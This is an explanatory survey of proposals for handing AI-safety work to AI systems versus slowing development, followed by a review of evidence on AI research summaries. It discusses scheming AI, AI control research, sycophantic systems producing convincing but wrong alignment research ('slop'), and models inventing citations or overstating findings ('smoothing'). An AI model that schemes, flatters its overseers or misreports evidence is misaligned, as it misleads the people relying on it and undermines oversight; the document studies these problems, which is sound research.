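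Given a good start, he thinks the AI systems would have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. This estimate leaves out much of what could go wrong earlier, because he assumes somebody has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make the tests badly misleading, such as tampering with the training data. If developers had a 50% chance of a good start, and every bad start ended in disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 45%.

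Greenblatt writes that a hurried handoff poses "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be far better. He expects that a few extra years would make the testing much easier, and that doing it all in a few months would probably be a mess. He would choose a rushed handoff only if developers can't get more time, and he doesn't argue for that choice at length.

He also wants people to decide how to govern the Earth in the long run and what to do with the resources of space, once the AI systems have dealt with the immediate dangers. Throughout, the systems would accept correction and shutdown from some group of people, or from an institution that people run. This division is hard to maintain in practice, though, because after a full handoff AI systems would settle many moral questions before people got to the largest ones. Greenblatt mentions an AI system that lobbies a government.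 It would have to decide how persuasive it may be, and whether the answer changes if a rival AI is already using extreme persuasion.

### Whether AI should make the moral decisions too

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that most high-stakes decisions should also eventually go to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values when they find good arguments. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under that pseudonym as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

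Adelstein thinks AI systems could become more virtuous than people because developers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution did not. They could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with a world full of superintelligent machines. He doesn't want them to preserve present-day values, because almost every past society did things that now look monstrous and he doubts that ours is an exception.

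Adelstein believes that most of the future's possible value depends on moral questions that philosophers have not settled. Totalists, for example, judge a population by the sum of its members' welfare, while critical-level theorists think that an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above some threshold. A universe full of barely happy beings could be nearly ideal on the first theory and bad on the second. Adelstein guesses that a compromise among reasonable theories would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers by moral values would achieve less than a tenth of what the compromise would. He expects the unsteered world if people remain in charge, because few people now ask what would be morally best.

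He sets six conditions for a handoff. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy, open to revising their values, consistent in their preferences and intelligent enough to make the decisions they are given. They should also have done lesser jobs well, such as running a company. For a while, people would make the major decisions in consultation with AI, and an early handoff would ideally include a legal way to reverse it.

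Bentham's Bulldog also argues against people taking an AI's advice but keeping the final say. He compares that to giving a beginner a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But even a beginner can see from Carlsen's record of wins that he plays better, and an AI system could not build up a record like that in ethics. He suggests benchmarks and a survey of professional philosophers, but philosophers disagree with each other about population ethics.

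Adelstein's other reason is that people would ignore the advice they most needed. He doubts that most people would care if a superintelligence told them that wild animal suffering was a moral emergency. He may well be right, but people who would reject an AI's advice are unlikely to give it the power to impose that advice. His answer is a bargain in which people keep control of the solar system and reflective AI systems govern the resources beyond it.

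Some readers of Forethought's newsletter agreed with him. The most sustained objection there came from a reader who argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI system's mind in a way they can't rewrite a person's, so giving such systems power would give their owners control of every institution. Adelstein replied that a system under a company's control would not count as virtuous, and that he supports handing power only to virtuous systems. The reader answered that an owner could build a truly virtuous system, wait for society to hand over power, and then seize control of it. Adelstein's conditions don't address this, because they describe the system before the handoff. His essay does propose requiring AI systems from several leading companies to agree on a plan, which would help as long as nobody could tamper with all of them.

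Other readers doubted that there are moral truths to discover. If there are none, Adelstein would have AI systems find a compromise among the values people would hold after careful reflection. One critic thought nobody had good enough data for this, adding that people kept explaining the critic's Brexit vote and always got the reasons wrong. On Forethought's podcast, the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubted that AI systems could evaluate and improve their own philosophy as well as the proposal needs.

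### What the companies say they plan

OpenAI and Anthropic have described something closer to Leike's alignment MVP than to Adelstein's proposal. In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team argued that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It later collapsed, as Transformer notes, but OpenAI still expects its automated researcher to work on alignment too.

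Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, and his aim has hardly changed. He hopes to build a model that matches his team at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He considers this much easier than aligning a system smarter than people. He acknowledged in January 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode", because its models weren't really superhuman. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he argues that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally as the models improve. Doing so requires enough time with each generation of models to learn from it.

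Anthropic has also expressed a hope like Adelstein's. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, the company says that if a true, universal ethics exists, it hopes Claude will eventually be a good agent according to that ethics. This hope concerns Claude's character and doesn't give Claude authority over anyone.

According to Transformer, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to leave safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Greenblatt says the companies fear humanity would otherwise be "left in the dust".

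## The case for slowing down because neither can be checked in time

Leike's hope that developers can improve their safeguards along with their models depends on people noticing when an AI system's research is wrong. People who hold the third view doubt that anyone will notice. They have a similar doubt about AI advisers, since a leader who can't judge alignment research can't easily tell whether an adviser's guidance on it is good or only sounds plausible. They conclude that AI development should slow down or stop until people know much more.

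### Research that only looks right

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He criticizes AI control, an approach promoted by Redwood Research that tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are scheming. Wentworth thinks this mostly guards against the wrong failure. He expects the first AI systems that transform research to be roughly as capable as people, and he doubts they would kill everyone. He sees a greater danger in the superintelligence that comes later. The early systems would have to work out how to align it, and he expects them to fail while appearing to succeed.

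He calls their output "slop", meaning work that looks fine on a shallow review but is wrong. Suppose a company asks its AI system how to align a superintelligence and gets a convincing answer. Nobody can try the answer on a real superintelligence without risking disaster, and the company's alignment team has only worked with weaker systems. The company adopts the method, lets its AI systems improve themselves, and discovers the mistake too late.

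Wentworth gives the example of AI-made pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like that, but a person who has never seen one has no reason to doubt the pictures. Someone has to look at a real chick to catch the error, and a similar check won't be possible for superintelligence because there will be none to look at.

None of this requires a hidden aim, so proof that the AI system wasn't scheming would not show that its research was correct. Asking the system to attack its own proposal might not help either. Wentworth thinks it is easier to find arguments that satisfy a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem, and a sycophantic system might find clever reasons why the team's favourite ideas will work.

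A commenter objected that people would also test these systems on problems with checkable answers, such as long-standing puzzles in physics. The reply was that the same system could produce real breakthroughs in physics and slop in alignment. When graders can't verify an answer, they have predictable biases, and training rewards a model for appealing to those biases. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers also succeeded on problems with checkable answers.

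Abram Demski found the argument plausible and described his experience of it in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). When he asked models for original mathematical proofs, they gave him arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove, and the newer models' mistakes took him longer to find. AI systems have since become far better at mathematics, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. But nobody has a similar checker for proposals to align a superintelligence, so his worry that AI systems are becoming convincing faster than they become truthful still applies there.

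Demski would work on making AI systems more truth-seeking, even though this might also make them more capable. One commenter thought the overall argument was inconsistent, because if an AI system's safety ideas are slop, its ideas for improving itself should be slop too, so it shouldn't become dangerous. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether a change improves a model now and discard those that don't. Testing whether a change will cause trouble several generations later is much harder.

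The same commenter also worried that developers will probably learn to build a superintelligence before they learn to align one, because they can build it by trial and error but can't safely align it that way. The commenter expects somebody to go ahead regardless, and so thinks it hardly matters whether AI assistants give a wrong answer about alignment or say "I don't know." Demski thinks an honest "I don't know" would be much better than slop, but he accepts that it wouldn't help if companies were determined to ignore it.

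### Whether a safe handoff already requires the solution

Wentworth and Greenblatt argued about what this means for handoff. Wentworth says that to hand over all the technical and strategic work safely, people would have to tell slop from good research and make sure that the first systems' more powerful descendants also stayed aligned. He thinks those two problems are the core of aligning a superintelligence, so anyone who could hand off safely would already have done the hard part. If he is right, the alignment MVP is not the easier target that Carlsmith takes it to be.

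Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true of handing the work to aliens, or to some other group of humans. Wentworth replied that aliens would get us killed through slop, while with humans it would depend on the details. That concession is important because, if people could safely rely on some groups of humans without first solving superintelligence alignment, the safety of handing the work to AI systems depends a good deal on how much they resemble those humans.

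Greenblatt also denies that people need to check whether the alignment research will still work on much stronger systems. They might instead examine a system's judgement and how it forms beliefs in other areas, and decide that both are good enough. The system might also reduce the danger in ways other than alignment research. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that good judgement on questions people can check carries over to questions they can't. The slop argument gives a specific reason to doubt that.

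He went further and said that careful, laborious use of today's methods could reduce the risk of handing off to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and possibly well below that. Wentworth could not think of a present-day technique that would plausibly work on a far more intelligent system, which might not be a neural network or reason in human language. Greenblatt pointed out that developers could deliberately keep building such systems with current methods. Wentworth granted that somebody could try, but thought it very unlikely. Many people would consider even a 25% chance of disaster a good reason to wait.

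Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, still thinks AI control deserves a substantial share of safety research, perhaps 20%. Wentworth later wrote that they had traced their disagreement to scheming in early systems, which he expects to be unlikely or comparatively easy to fix, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Another critic told Shlegeris that if a method got good research out of AI, companies would use it to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, and the critic answered that it applies to almost any plan that doesn't include a pause. If they are both right, even excellent automated alignment research might not be useful without a slowdown.

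### MIRI's case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, goes much further and says the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon.

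MIRI's objection to testing is that a system with no real chance of taking power is in a different situation from one that has a chance. Someone deciding whether to give a candidate great power would learn nothing by giving him power in a board game while he knew they were watching. People could eventually develop a theory that predicts how an AI system will behave when it has a real chance of taking power, but the only full test would be to give a superintelligence that chance.

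MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme could pick out the right solution. Choosing the right experts to run it would require the same rare expertise. Candidates would have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their ideas, even to themselves. The programme's leaders would also have to be willing to reject every proposal they received, perhaps for years. This extends Wentworth's worry from individual researchers to institutions, since a government could spend enormous sums on automated alignment research and still have nobody who could tell whether it had worked.

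MIRI therefore wants an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Its most urgent request is an "off switch", the infrastructure governments would need to shut down frontier AI projects. Governments would have to track the relevant chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who reject a full ban will support the off switch, because it would also help with lesser emergencies.

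Its staff have drafted an international agreement that would limit the size of training runs, verify the limits by tracking chips, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist and that new ways of developing AI could weaken the agreement.

### Making people smarter

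*The Problem* suggests that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is more pessimistic. In a reply that someone reposted under MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he said he no longer believed that today's civilisation would succeed even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it can't tell real alignment research from bogus research. He thought people would first have to become more intelligent. According to a discussion of the same update, he and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They want a worldwide halt long enough to enhance human minds, after which the enhanced people would work on alignment.

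In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they prefer making humans smarter to asking AI for help. *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that alignment is probably solvable, but that people are not yet intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. According to *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, researchers "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might recognise their own blind spots and get alignment right on the first try. People also have some chance of telling which humans are kind. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the plan would be easy or certain to work.

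*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which makes the case for human intelligence amplification, argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk of extinction. Its argument is that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. The first claim is weak, because less able researchers might never build a superintelligence and more able ones might build it sooner. A halt that held would remove most of this problem, which is a reason to treat the halt and amplification as one proposal.

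Time is the other difficulty. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* had researched the subject for a few years before moving to AI alignment. He thought that altering the genes people pass on could do a lot over several generations, but that there wasn't enough time for even one. Children born with such changes would need about two decades to become researchers. Other proposals would enhance adults or copy human brains into computers, but they depend on technology that nobody has.

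Carlsmith takes enhancement seriously too, partly because enhanced people might have human values by default, whereas developers would have to build those values into an AI system. But he says that anyone who thinks an alignment MVP couldn't solve the problem needs to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI safety depends on progress in philosophy, made a different objection to Yudkowsky. If policymakers can't tell whether alignment research is real, they can't tell that Yudkowsky is right about how hard it is. A campaign for a halt that relied only on this argument could also lose support after a few years of apparent progress. Dai suggested also giving other reasons for a pause.

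### Keeping AI as a tool

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. The ban would still leave people with a great deal of AI, because he would allow systems that lack at least one of the three, which he calls Tool AI. For example, a program that plays Go better than anyone is intelligent but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be broad without acting by itself.

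To enforce the limit, governments would track the computing power companies use and set hard caps on it, both for training AI systems and for running them. He thinks enforcement is feasible because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and it would rely partly on security features in those chips. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while those who built more limited systems would get some protection from liability.

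For Aguirre, a tool must do more than usually obey. He thinks people should make the important decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its developer should be able to give the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that number. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove such things about short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do it for much larger ones.

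Much of what he wants to build within the limit would fit into Forethought's list. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay, he describes systems that trace a claim from the raw data to the conclusion, so people can see how anyone knows it is true. Others would help groups find agreements, mediate disputes, or let someone put questions to a model of a city's views. He wants AI assistants to have a legal duty to put their users' interests first. Like Forethought, he doesn't expect the market to supply these tools on its own.

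The main difference is that Finnveden and Forethought want the tools early because stronger AI may be coming soon, while Aguirre wants them instead of stronger AI, at least until people can build it safely. Finnveden's and Forethought's proposals can go ahead without a ban. Someone could easily support both positions, since good tools might help officials see why a limit was needed and help countries negotiate it.

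Aguirre admits that the boundary is hard to maintain. Improving a system in one of the three respects tends to improve it in the others, and a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He also thought Tool AI was "probably manageable" only while it stayed close to the best systems of early 2025. Companies have since put large numbers of autonomous agents to work, such as Anthropic's 30,000, so a government that adopted his plan now might have to restrict systems that businesses already rely on.

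### Advisers that might recommend stopping

Ben Goldhaber connects the case for better tools with the case for slowing down. He imagines powerful but not superhuman AI systems that advise decision-makers across society, running simulations to work out where each policy might lead. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building ever more capable successors) is as dangerous as many people fear, honest and competent advisers should notice this and advise against it. People who trusted the advice with good reason could then coordinate around it. On this account, a government would need advisers good enough to reach the right conclusion, whatever that turned out to be, and wouldn't need to be convinced by MIRI today.

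Dai has similarly suggested that AI systems with enough strategic competence might realise they were not good enough at alignment or philosophy to build their successors safely, and might help people bring about a pause. A commenter on Wentworth's essay expects AI systems to produce convincing demonstrations of the risks of racing, as well as give advice. Companies might still race if each thought it would be more careful than its rivals.

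Goldhaber names three ways his own story could fail. One is that developers have an incentive to train away any concerns their models express about AI development. A company that sells AI could easily start treating "you should stop building this" as a fault to correct. Sycophancy could also suppress these concerns without anyone intending it. Goldhaber compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health rather than every wish and also has duties to the public. A model that users reward for agreeing with them may stop acting on such duties.

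The remaining failure is fragmentation. Different models may give different advice, and people who tolerate more risk may follow the bolder advice. Some groups would then hold back while others raced ahead, and those holding back would lose their reason to do so. Goldhaber thinks shared institutions, such as structured debates or new kinds of scientific body, could bring the advice into closer agreement. He would also test AI systems for good habits of reasoning and build a common body of knowledge for them to reason from.

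Dai doubted that developers could create such advisers without also making AI more dangerous, and Greenblatt has a similar worry about the systems he would hand off to. Current AI systems learn less from each piece of data than people do, which leaves them weaker at philosophy and long-term strategy, where data is scarce. Good advice about an intelligence explosion depends on both. If developers fixed this by making AI systems learn as efficiently as humans, the systems might also become far more capable at everything else.

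Goldhaber agreed that good judgement would not outpace general capabilities by itself. Developers would have to change how AI systems learn, invest heavily in collecting examples of good reasoning on hard-to-judge questions, or build elaborate software around existing models to improve their reasoning. He hoped a competition run by the Future of Life Foundation might produce prototypes of such software, but he had no ready example of the data collection. Dai's objection doesn't rule out these routes, but nobody has yet shown that either of the safer ones works well enough.

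### What the extra time would be for

How much a slowdown would help each of these plans depends on how long it lasted. A year or two could give Greenblatt more time to test systems before a handoff and Goldhaber more time to improve advisers, but that would do almost nothing for a plan that begins with enhancing human intelligence. MIRI's proposed halt would last until there is a scientific consensus that superintelligence can be safe.

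Wentworth would use the time to learn how alignment methods carry over to kinds of AI that nobody has built yet, so that people could recognise good research when an AI produced it. A commenter on his essay adds that deep technical understanding also helps institutions. Electrical engineers, for example, understand their subject well enough that regulators can write sensible rules and ordinary engineers can do good work without fooling themselves. Aguirre would use the time to work on science and government, and would let humanity as a whole decide whether to build anything beyond tools.

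Critics of a pause think this underrates ordinary research. *Against Doom and Pause AI* quotes with approval a researcher who came to believe that aligning current kinds of AI agent is "fairly straightforward", and that normal progress has a good chance of achieving it within ten years. The same researcher thinks that systems that keep learning or improve themselves would need constant adjustment rather than one good starting point. MIRI could accept the claim about current agents and still want a halt, because its fear is about superintelligence. Ten years could also be too long if Christiano is right that AI will start to improve much faster within a year or two.

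Waiting also has a downside. Aguirre accepts that cures for many diseases would take longer without AGI, but argues that almost everyone would still receive the benefits if people waited until they could build it safely. People who die before the cures arrive would not. How much their loss should count against a delay depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it and whether governments would enforce it.

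## How reliable AI research summaries and explanations are

Wentworth's worry about slop applies most to proposals that nobody can test. Research summaries should be easier to check, because a reader who doubts one can open the papers it cites, but people mostly use summaries to avoid reading the papers. Summaries should therefore be judged mainly by whether the people who rely on them end up with true beliefs they can use.

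An AI summary of research can mislead a reader in four ways. Suppose a safety researcher reads a summary that cites a paper for the claim that probes (simple tests of a model's internal activity) detect deception in AI models. The paper may not exist. It may be about something else. It may support the claim, while three other papers that the summary leaves out found that probes fail. Or it may report only that a probe worked on one small model that researchers had trained to lie. The researcher could discover an invented paper in a minute, but she would have to know the field well to notice the omitted ones.

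### How a synthesis system works

OpenScholar is a useful system to examine because its builders published the design, code and data. It answers scientific questions from a library of 45 million open-access papers (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). It does this in five steps, and errors can enter at each one.

The first step is the search. OpenScholar divides papers into blocks of 250 words and represents the meaning of each block as a list of numbers. It does the same with the question and picks the 100 blocks whose numbers are closest. It also looks for papers through Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and through a web search. If a paper is behind a paywall, the system has access to the abstract at most. The Semantic Scholar search puts the most-cited papers first, which favours a famous result over a recent correction. Splitting papers into short blocks can also separate a finding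 from a limitation mentioned three pages later.

A ranking model then reads the question together with each block and scores the block's relevance. For questions that need several papers, OpenScholar gives the writing model the ten highest-scoring blocks, with no more than three from any one paper. The writing model doesn't receive the other blocks unless a later search retrieves them. The ranking model learned from another AI model's scores, so it may have inherited that model's mistakes.

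A language model then drafts an answer and links its citations to the blocks. It may add information from its training, or claim more than a block supports. Giving it more blocks doesn't necessarily help. The answers of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, got worse when it received more than ten blocks, although a version the team had trained for the task could handle 20.

In the fourth step, the same model writes up to three criticisms of its draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises. Revising can make an answer worse. When Asai and colleagues used the process to produce training data, an AI judge preferred the first draft to the final one about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the answer or made it repetitive. A model that reviews its own work may also miss the same things it missed while writing the draft.

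Finally, the model looks for scientific claims that lack support and adds citations to them. Because the claim came before the citation, the model may cite a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim.

Asai and colleagues removed some of these steps and measured the effect with a citation score out of 100, which combines the share of claims that have supporting citations with the share of citations that support their claims. Removing the ranking step lowered their small model's score from 48 to 28, while removing the final citation check lowered it only to 44. At least for this system, what the writing model gets to read seems to matter more than how carefully it checks the citations afterwards.

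Many newer tools, often called deep-research agents, search in several rounds and divide the work among several AI agents. An error in one agent's notes can then end up in another agent's report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to trace such errors by sampling sentences from every agent's output and checking the ones that need a citation.

### What OpenScholar's tests showed

Asai and colleagues had experts write nearly 3,000 questions, mostly in biomedicine, neuroscience and computer science. For 100 of the computer science questions, experts listed what a good answer should contain, and an AI model graded the answers partly against those lists. GPT-4o scored 45 by itself, the small model scored 51, and GPT-4o with OpenScholar scored almost 58.

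The citations were weaker, and no system in the comparison scored above 48 for citations on the computer science questions. The team thinks its measure may be too strict, since the support for a sentence is often in a neighboring citation. Even so, a reader could not assume that a sentence's own citation supported it.

The team also asked 16 experts to compare AI answers with answers that other experts had spent about an hour writing. The 16 experts preferred the answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time and those from the small model 51% of the time, but preferred those from GPT-4o without OpenScholar only 32% of the time. They preferred OpenScholar's answers mainly because they included more information. The answers from OpenScholar with GPT-4o were also 2.4 times as long as the human ones, so the team shortened 50 of them to about the same length. The experts liked the shortened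 answers at least as much as the human ones in 75% of cases.

This is good evidence that experts find such summaries broad and useful, but much weaker evidence that the summaries are true. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to read many of the cited papers. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have judged the overall quality of the writing rather than carefully checking the facts.

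The models in these tests are now old, but the approach is still in use. Ai2, the research institute that built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, has since used the work in its research assistant, Asta, and its deep-research agent, DR Tulu. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper.

### Citations that are invented or don't support the claim

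When GPT-4o answered without retrieving documents, it invented 79% of the papers it cited in computer science and 95% of those in biomedicine. OpenScholar's small model invented none. A system that takes its citations from documents it has just retrieved has little opportunity to invent them, so good design reduces this failure more than any other.

Better models alone haven't solved the problem of invented references. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 did at least as well as senior trainees on a 2024 orthopaedics exam, but it invented or misrepresented a third of its references. It did this even when its answer was correct and its reasoning was otherwise sound, so a correct answer doesn't mean its references can be trusted. Deep-research agents may also invent web addresses. Existing tests of these agents don't check for that, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations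 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

The tests measure whether a cited page supports the claim. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) gave AI systems 100 PhD-level research tasks. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with web search. Google's Gemini agent supplied the most supporting citations, about 111 per report, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's agent. A long list of references is therefore a poor guide to whether any one of them supports its claim. On DRACO, a newer set of 100 tasks based on real requests from Perplexity's users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests are graded differently, so the lower score doesn't mean that the tools have become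 worse.

Errors are harder to catch when a summary cites a relevant paper but overstates what the paper did. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave six current AI systems 40 research questions and asked whether anyone had already studied each one. The questions came from papers that a 2026 conference had accepted as new and that appeared after the systems' training. Zyskind hid those papers from the search. The systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper had answered a question or come close, and 34 of those claims were wrong.

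The systems could recognise most of these errors. When Zyskind had them check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having covered most of it. When someone had studied a question and the systems had the relevant paper, they said so plainly at least 88% of the time.

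Some hedging is reasonable, because most new papers build on a close predecessor. But Zyskind found that many of the papers at issue left several key parts of the question unanswered. A safety researcher who asked about her own idea might drop a project that nobody had done. Newer models may not solve this. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately, but their answers to the user differed more from those judgments.

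### Evidence that goes missing

Missing evidence is the hardest failure to measure, because an evaluator has to know what the summary should have included. Researchers can use systematic reviews for this, comparing the studies an AI system selects with those the human reviewers agreed on after trying to find every relevant study on a question.

*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compares three modes of GPT-5 with human reviewers at nine stages of a review. The automatic mode was good at tasks with clear rules, such as writing the criteria for including studies, but it tended to throw out too many articles during screening. The agent mode was better at interpreting studies and more often kept too many. Keeping too many is the safer mistake, because a person can remove an irrelevant study later but may never look at one the system discarded.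 This was a small trial in one field, so it is weak evidence of how often these errors occur elsewhere.

An AI tool can also find contrary evidence and leave it out of its summary. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses the term "smoothing" for drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than a report's own sources justify. In one example, a report concluded that one way of building image generators looked more promising than another, citing a paper in which people preferred images from the first kind of system. But that system scored lower on an automated test in the same paper, and other papers the report cited found the rival approach competitive.

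To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues take a report's main conclusions and have two AI agents search everything the report cites, one for support and the other for anything that limits or contradicts the conclusions. An AI judge then compares each conclusion with the evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading.

By this measure, between 23% and 32% of the conclusions from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol were misleading, depending on the set of questions. The figure was 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Around 60% or more of DR Tulu's conclusions were misleading, although Ai2 built it on the lessons of OpenScholar. These scores depend on how an AI judge decides whether a missing qualification matters, so the large differences between systems are probably more reliable than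 any single percentage.

The measure also covers only the documents that a report cites. If an agent misses a paper that contradicts its conclusion, the conclusion can still get a perfect score. The share of conclusions that misrepresent the whole literature could therefore be higher, and nobody can estimate it without an independent search.

### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Even a summary of a single paper can overstate the findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader: dropping the numbers and limits, so that a result about certain patients becomes a claim about patients in general; moving the finding from the past tense to the present; and turning it into a recommendation.

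One paper reported that either of two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary of the paper by the model Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for that group. A doctor who read only the summary would not know which doses the trial used or how long it lasted.

Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B than in the original medical abstracts. Summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the AI summaries, though this comparison didn't include Claude.

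Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, roughly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary. *CalBrief* (2026), by contrast, reports that models became too cautious when given an explicit policy for matching claims to the strength of the evidence, so instructing a model to be careful evidently isn't enough by itself.

Peters and Chin-Yee's definition of overgeneralisation is arguably too broad. One of their examples is rewriting a study's finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats to say that coffee "does not" significantly increase them. Few readers would be misled by that change. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised always equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so a stricter definition might give much lower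 rates. The diabetes example would still count under any sensible definition.

No one seems to have repeated this experiment on current models, and the evidence from models released in between is mixed. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 often recognised weak evidence but also frequently overstated conclusions. When asked whether a shoulder operation helps people with muscular dystrophy, it acknowledged that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes" instead of the correct "no evidence". It sometimes confused "no evidence" with "no", which would mean that researchers had looked for a benefit and found none. The same confusion would be serious in AI safety, where "nobody has tested this model for scheming" and "tests found no scheming" should lead to different decisions.

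*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with expert summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation and found no significant differences. A consensus statement is easy to summarize in one respect, because experts have already weighed the conflicting studies and agreed on the wording.

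### Whether readers understand or only feel they do

All of these tests examine the text. None of them measures what a person understands after reading it.

This would not be hard to test. Researchers could give one group a paper on probes, another an AI explanation of it, and a third an expert's explanation, all with the same reading time. Everyone would first rate how well they understood the paper, then answer questions it doesn't directly address, such as whether the probe should work on a model that nobody had trained to lie. If the group with the AI explanation felt as confident as the others but did worse, the explanation would have made them feel they understood more than they did. The expert explanation is needed for comparison because any short text leaves things out, so people who read the AI explanation might do worse than those who read the paper just because it was shorter.

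The existing evidence is more indirect. Zyskind cites studies in which explanations and expressions of uncertainty affected how much people trusted an AI system's answer. This is some reason for concern, because a fluent explanation could raise a reader's trust without improving her understanding.

Readers may also interpret a sentence differently from the system that wrote it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and AI models interpret scientific conclusions, including broad claims without numbers, such as "parental warmth is protective". The models rated these conclusions more highly than either group of people did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred the broad form for reporting science, while the people clearly disliked it. Some readers might therefore discount a sweeping claim, which would limit the harm, but they would still have to guess the missing qualification.

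Zyskind had AI models stand in for human readers and decide whether to pursue a project. The models recommended explaining what was new about the project 84% of the time after reading an answer that didn't plainly say the question was open, and 23% of the time after reading one that did. Even without a plain answer, they usually recognised that the question was open and almost never recommended dropping the project. If people react the same way, a reader can correctly understand that a question is open and still undervalue her idea. However, AI models are a doubtful substitute for human readers here because they respond differently from people to broad claims.

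Readers also can't rely on style to tell whether AI wrote a summary. In the psychiatry trial, expert reviewers correctly identified the source of 58% of the human summaries and 61% of the GPT-5 ones, where guessing would give about 50%. They did better with the deep-research mode's summaries, recognising 81% of them.

### What a summary has to show its reader

A citation helps a reader only if she can quickly see what it supports. At a minimum, a summary should show the passage behind each important claim and state what the study examined. For research on scheming, that would include which models the researchers tested and whether they had trained those models to misbehave. The summary should also show the strongest evidence against its conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues' second agent can already look for such evidence.

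Readers also need to know whether each claim rests on a full paper, an abstract or a search result. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and nobody could tell this from the finished report. Readers need this information even though opening more pages can't be the main difference between good and bad systems, since Luna's conclusions were among the least smoothed. A record of the search terms and rejected papers would also give an expert a chance to notice what was missing.

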